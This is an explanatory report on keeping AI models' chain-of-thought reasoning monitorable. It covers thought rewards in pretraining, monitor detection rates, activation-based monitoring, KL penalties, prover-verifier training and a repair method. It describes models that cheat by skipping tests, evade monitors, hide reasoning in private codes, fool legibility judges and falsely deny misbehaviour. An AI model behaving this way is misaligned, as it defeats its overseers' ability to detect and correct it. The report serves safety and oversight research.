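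This kind of safety case relies on a model needing its thoughts to plan an escape, and on a monitor being able to recognise the plan. A model with an opaque style might still need its thoughts to plan, but a monitor could no longer recognise what it was planning. If a model can encode its reasoning, Schulz advises either giving up this kind of safety case or retraining the model under less of the pressure that led to the encoding.

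The first claim and similar arguments are getting weaker even without predictive-gain rewards. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Even perfectly legible thoughts would then show less of its reasoning, and an opaque style would add to this problem.

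Even perfectly legible thoughts would then show less of the model's reasoning. So arguments of this kind are getting weaker whether or not developers use predictive-gain rewards, and an opaque style would weaken them further.

Monitors could fall back on the model's actions. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, counts actions and outputs among the evidence that makes a system monitorable. How well this works depends on the misbehaviour. In the frontier training run that Baker and colleagues monitored, a monitor limited to actions missed most of the early exits but caught 80 per cent of the cases where the model raised an error to skip the tests. It missed more misbehaviour than the monitor that also read thoughts, but its alarms were about as reliable, with precision of 81 per cent compared with 77 per cent.

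When a monitor misses more cheating, the absence of a flag is also weaker evidence that the model behaved honestly. Suppose a model cheats on one task in ten and false alarms are rare enough to ignore. With the 95 per cent detection rate that Baker and colleagues measured for a monitor that reads both thoughts and actions, an unflagged attempt has about a 0.6 per cent chance of involving cheating. With the 60 per cent rate for actions alone, the chance is about 4.3 per cent, roughly eight times as high.

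An opaque reasoning style could do broader damage than the accidental grading at OpenAI. Redwood Research judged that if the grading did any harm, it would mostly have reduced OpenAI's evidence about the model's goals, because the thoughts would probably still reveal a damaging action. If nobody can follow the thoughts, monitors lose evidence about both the model's goals and its damaging actions.

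### Reading internal activity instead

Researchers can also look for a model's reasoning in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Better reconstruction earns a higher reward. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

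This reward is similar to predictive gain. It favours text that another computation can use, but does not explicitly favour readability or truth. The descriptions still read as plausible explanations and became more informative during training, which is mild evidence that a reward for usefulness can leave text readable. But plausible descriptions can be wrong, and since both parts start as copies of the model under study, a model with a private style might describe its activations in that style too.

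Monitoring could also use individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their base versions, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This kind of comparison doesn't need readable thoughts from either model, so it could partly make up for the missing baseline.

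Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that most neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes this as an important result but doubts that it means interpretability will soon be solved. Knowing what single neurons respond to is not yet enough to follow a long plan.

Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI is also investigating activation monitoring, after GPT-6 Astra's monitorability declined. Lindsey argues that concern about declining monitorability makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that read internal activity. A developer who made a model's thoughts opaque today would be relying on these tools before that work is finished.

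## What developers can choose, and what each choice costs

The surest way to avoid an illegible style from pretraining is not to reward thoughts during pretraining, but this sacrifices some accuracy. In experiments by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, models trained without RLP scored 2.6 to 2.8 points lower after post-training than models trained with it.

### Whether and when to reward thoughts

A developer can get part of that benefit from imitation, by training on text where a teacher model has inserted thoughts. Imitation produced most of the final improvement in the Llama experiments by Tan and colleagues. The developer can also read the thoughts before training on them.

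If the developer still wants rewards, a short stage may be enough, and it leaves the wording less time to drift. Tan and colleagues trained one model with 7,000 steps of imitation, then varied the length of the reward stage. After outcome reinforcement learning, the model averaged 33.5 with no reward stage, 36.6 with 1,000 steps and 37.9 with 5,000. A fifth of the steps produced roughly 70 per cent of the gain, though that share is only approximate because the scores don't rise smoothly (3,000 steps gave 35.7). These rewards came from a judge that compared continuations, so a predictive-gain reward might need more steps or fewer.

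RLP's results give little reason to start early. Hatamizadeh and colleagues raised Nemotron's average score by 12 points with a billion tokens of RLP after a fifth of pretraining, and by 18.5 points with 250 million tokens near the end. Their strongest final results came from late use. They did not resume ordinary pretraining after the early run, so an early start might still have benefits they couldn't see.

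The cautious order is ordinary pretraining, then training the model to imitate readable reasoning, then a short stage of reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about how long the reasoning stays readable after imitation, as the dispute over Claude shows. Imitation improves a weak model's scores, but it may lower a strong model's. It made Qwen3-8B-Base considerably worse until reinforcement learning reversed the decline.

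### A penalty for leaving readable wording

Once the rewards begin, a developer can add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model. The reference model has to write readable thoughts itself, so a copy saved after the imitation stage would work better than a raw base model.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested two strengths of penalty, β, on Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

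| | No penalty | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.12 | 75.86 | 74.30 |
| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 30.31 | 28.00 | 32.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.15 | 31.58 | 30.80 |
| GPQA | 27.51 | 25.50 | 26.00 |
| Overall average, seven tests | 42.17 | 41.35 | 41.44 |

The penalty also used more memory and made each step slower, because a second model has to process every thought. This adds about 2N operations per thought token to the earlier estimate of 8N, an increase of a quarter. Hatamizadeh and colleagues left the penalty out because of its effect on scores, memory use and speed, and did not compare how readable the thoughts were with and without it.

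A loss of 0.7 or 0.8 points is small, and some of it may be noise. Training with the tenfold stronger penalty gave a slightly better score than training with the weaker one. The averages also differed by up to 0.7 points in the experiment on the lagged copy's decay rate, even though that rate should have no effect on training if the published equations are right.

However, these penalties may have been too weak to protect the wording. If training runs long enough, a KL penalty leads to the odds

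$$\frac{\pi(g)}{\pi(p)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p)}\exp\left(\frac{r_g-r_p}{\beta}\right)$$

between a garbled thought g and a plain thought p. In the earlier example, the garbled thought earned 0.118 more reward. Suppose the reference is a thousand times more likely to write the plain one. The two thoughts then become equally likely when β is 0.118/ln 1,000, or about 0.017. That is 17 times the stronger penalty in the table, and with anything weaker the garbled thought wins in the end. A penalty of that strength might cost much more than 0.8 points, and nobody appears to have measured it for RLP.

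### Giving the thought to a different reader

In RLP, the same model writes a thought and makes the prediction from it, which makes a private code possible. A developer could instead have a second model make the prediction, which would use the earlier test for private codes as the reward. A code that only the first model understands would then get no reward. If the second model is small, this adds little computation.

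In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model against a weaker reader. They first rewarded a GPT-4-family model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model's solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. This happened despite a small KL penalty, another reason to doubt that a weak one is enough.

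They then trained the model, called the prover, together with a much smaller verifier:

1. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. Tell the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. Reward the helpful prover for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. Train a new verifier on solutions that include the latest ones, and repeat.

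After several rounds, the helpful prover was far more accurate than before training, and people could judge its solutions as well as they could then. It was still less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The procedure also produces a model that is good at writing subtly wrong solutions, and a developer would have to keep that model under control.

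Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training computation worked well. A verifier with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate but poorly legible solutions. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that badly chosen settings caused the last two results.

Under a predictive-gain reward, a weaker reader creates a new problem because the writer can earn reward for a bare guess. When the writer is also the reader, a bare guess earns nothing on average because it adds nothing to the model's own prediction, but it can improve a weaker reader's prediction. Suppose "sunlight" follows a passage 80 per cent of the time and "light" 20 per cent, and the writer predicts this correctly while the reader gives each 50 per cent. If the writer puts "probably sunlight" and this moves the reader to 80 and 20, the average reward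 is 0.193, even though the thought contains no reasoning. Training could then produce readable thoughts that show none of the working. A reader of similar ability from a separate training run would reduce this problem.

### Rewording or grading the thoughts

A developer can also have a second model rewrite each thought in its own words before the original reader uses it to make a prediction. The meaning should survive the rewriting, but most of what is hidden in odd spelling, punctuation or choice of synonyms won't, and the reward can't reinforce what is lost. Bakker and Anwar use a different safeguard against private codes, described below. None of the methods for rewarding thoughts on pretraining text includes a rewriting step, so its benefit is inferred from how the reward works.

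Rewriting would add a fair amount of compute, because the second model has to read the thought and write a new one, and the first model has to read the result. If both models are the same size, this adds about 6N operations per thought token to RLP's 8N, an increase of 75 per cent. With a rewriter a tenth as large, the increase would be about 30 per cent. The rewriter could also correct a mistake or supply a missing step, and the original thought would then be rewarded for the rewriter's work.

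The most direct method is to have a judge grade each thought for readability and add the grade to the reward:

$$R(c)=r(c)+\lambda L(c)$$

Here L is the grade and λ is its weight. If a judge gave the plain thought 4 out of 4 and the garbled one 1, any λ above 0.118/3, or about 0.04, would give the plain thought the higher total score. In a run the size of RLP's main one, the judge would have to read about 10 million thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, unless it graded only a sample.

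Grading a model's reasoning for readability risks teaching it to satisfy the judge without revealing how it reasons. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* cites an earlier experiment in which models easily fooled legibility judges during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's 2025 experiment with a penalty for suspicious thoughts shows that readable text can leave out what matters. A grade for readability alone is less dangerous than that penalty, because a readable thought can still describe what the model is doing. But if a model already depends on a private code, the grade rewards it for embedding that code in readable prose. The grade is therefore safer when a model's reasoning starts out readable than when developers use it to fix reasoning that is already illegible.

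The Frontier Model Forum recommends that, all else equal, developers avoid training models' thoughts to "look nice", and it declines to recommend publishing those thoughts. Korbak and colleagues take no position on publication because it could pressure developers to make the thoughts look safe. They are more open to training the reasoning itself, which might make models reason more safely, and they call for research on the tradeoff.

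### Checking during training

Every option above works better if the developer finds out early that the wording is drifting. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* provides a prompt that lets any capable language model grade thoughts for legibility and coverage. Coverage is how much of the reasoning behind the output appears in the thought. Bakker and Anwar combine the two grades, each from 0 to 4, into one score:

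$$M=\sqrt{\text{legibility}\times\text{coverage}}$$

A thought that is perfectly clear (4) but leaves out most of the reasoning (1) scores only 2. This is useful for scoring short thoughts about the next token, which can be easy to read but contain almost no reasoning.

A judge can miss a private code that looks like ordinary prose, so the developer should also measure at each checkpoint how much the thoughts help a different model. The developer should use the same second model at every checkpoint, because switching it could also change the result.

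These checks take very little compute. Three thousand thoughts contain at most about 6 million tokens, while RLP's main run could have generated up to 20 billion. Checking that many thoughts at each of ten checkpoints would mean reading about 0.3 per cent as many tokens as the run could generate.

After fine-tuning, the developer can use tests that require the model to answer questions. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for calculating its monitorability score.

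A bad result from a check helps only if the developer acts on it. Going back to an earlier copy of the model discards all the training since then, so much less is lost if checks are frequent. In the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (neuralese is reasoning in a model's internal numbers instead of words), one participant points out that repeating a training run is extremely expensive and expects developers to settle for a half-measure, such as a little fine-tuning to "fix" monitorability.

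### Repairing a model afterwards

Bakker and Anwar's method, from October 2026, is a more serious attempt at such a repair. For each prompt x, the model writes several thoughts, each followed by an output. The method then calculates how probable every output would have been after every thought. The reward for thought z_i, which led to output o_i, is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\log\frac{p(o_i\mid x,z_i)}{q_i}$$

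where |o_i| is the length of the output and q_i is its average probability across all the thoughts for that prompt. On average, this estimates the mutual information between thought and output, meaning how much the thought tells a reader about the output beyond what the prompt already does.

Suppose a model answers "9" after one thought and "7" after another. If "9" has a probability of 0.9 after the first thought and 0.1 after the second, the average is 0.5 and the first thought's reward is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588. If "9" were equally likely after either thought, the reward would be zero.

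The method caps the reward, so the most informative quarter of thoughts gets no extra reward and training concentrates on the rest. It also limits how far the model's outputs after a given thought can move from the starting model's. It needs no judge or examples of misbehaviour, so the model gets no feedback from a particular monitor that it could learn to evade.

This reward is similar to RLP's. Both compare the log-probability of some text after a thought with a baseline, and both are higher when the thought makes the text more probable. But RLP uses text from existing documents, so it rewards thoughts that help the model predict them. Bakker and Anwar use the model's own output, so their reward favours thoughts that reveal what the model is about to do, whether or not that output is correct.

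Neither reward requires readable wording. A private code that fully determined each output would score very well on mutual information. The limit on outputs discourages such a code, because giving an old phrase a new meaning changes what the model does after reading it. The model can then improve mainly by writing different thoughts in words that keep their existing meanings. RLP has no such limit, which could explain why the mutual information reward might restore readability that RLP's reward could erode.

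It also suggests that the repair might fail if RLP had already taught the starting model a private code. The limit preserves the meanings that words have for the starting model, so it would tend to preserve the code too. A developer would probably have to fine-tune the model on readable reasoning first and then use the result as the starting model.

Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models that had become harder to monitor through deliberate training:

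| What the earlier training did | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded short thoughts | Monitorability score out of 4 on GPQA-Diamond (originally 3.79) | 3.48 | 3.66 |
| Rewarded evading a monitor | Share of cheating that a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Taught concealment through synthetic documents | Share of false denials that a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

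According to the paper's abstract, the method recovered most or all of the lost monitorability, but the detailed results are more mixed. The model with short thoughts regained 56 per cent of what it had lost on GPQA-Diamond, 42 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 24 per cent on AIME problems. The second model still hid most of its remaining cheating. Without the limit on outputs, the monitor caught 54.5 per cent of that model's cheating but also wrongly flagged 20.1 per cent of honest solutions, compared with 3.9 per cent with the limit.

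Part of the improvement came from better behaviour. The second model's cheating rate fell from 86.3 to 26.6 per cent, and the third model's rate of false denials fell from 55.6 to 24.5 per cent. But a method can make a model cheat less without making its reasoning easier to read.

None of the three models became harder to monitor because of reinforcement learning during pretraining. The first was quite readable before the repair: since coverage can't exceed 4, its average score of 3.48 means that legibility averaged at least 3.48²/4, or about 3.0. The method has therefore mostly had to recover missing or hidden content, not translate a style that people couldn't follow. Bakker and Anwar leave open whether the gains would survive further training.

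The repair also increases token use at inference. On GPQA-Diamond, it reversed about a fifth of the token savings from the first model's shorter thoughts. It made another model's thoughts on ethical questions roughly twice as long.

### Incentives and public commitments

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes the commercial difficulty as a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models' reasoning readable, but each may fear losing to a competitor that doesn't. Developers could coordinate through voluntary agreements, national policy or international treaties. How much coordination is necessary depends on how much a developer loses by keeping reasoning readable, compared with the benefit to society.

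Small and medium-sized models are known to score a few points lower on tests when they are pretrained without thought rewards. A cautious developer could accept that loss, though three points can matter to a company that sells its model on benchmark results. Forgoing thought rewards would be harder if they turned out to improve frontier models' scores much more.

Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI researchers attributed the decline in transparency from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra partly to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation. Earlier OpenAI research had found that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, which becomes expensive over millions of requests.

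Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes an architectural change that lets OpenAI's models think for longer before writing each token of their chain of thought. The change seems to make the models more capable, but it may leave less of their reasoning in the text. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had raised concerns about the change, lost their jobs at OpenAI around the start of October 2026. All three had co-written the 2025 paper that urged developers to protect monitorability. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that raising concerns played no part in the decision. The researchers dispute its account.

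OpenAI has called on researchers across the industry to preserve monitorability, and Guan and colleagues describe monitoring thoughts as an important part of its safety strategy. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that in March 2026 OpenAI also began to publish how often a model can change its reasoning on request, for example by avoiding a particular word. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't control its thoughts will find it hard to disguise them. In thoughts of 10,000 characters, GPT-5.4 Thinking changed its reasoning as requested 0.3 per cent of the time.

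By October the results had changed. Financial Express reported that on shorter thoughts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Publishing the measure let outsiders see the change, but OpenAI still released the model.

Public information is also incomplete. Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about four indicators: how natural a model's thoughts are, how faithful they are, how well a monitor detects misbehaviour, and how much reading the thoughts helps the monitor. None of the three covers all four indicators.

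Outside assessors may fill some of the gaps. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to work against the company and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind that behaviour. Its access includes selected training checkpoints and relevant training data. Apollo will publish two reports, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information.

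None of these statements commits a developer to keeping thought rewards out of pretraining, or even to disclosing them. A company that leaves them out therefore can't be sure its competitors do too. A developer could state the training objective used at each stage without reducing its model's accuracy, although this could reveal a useful method.
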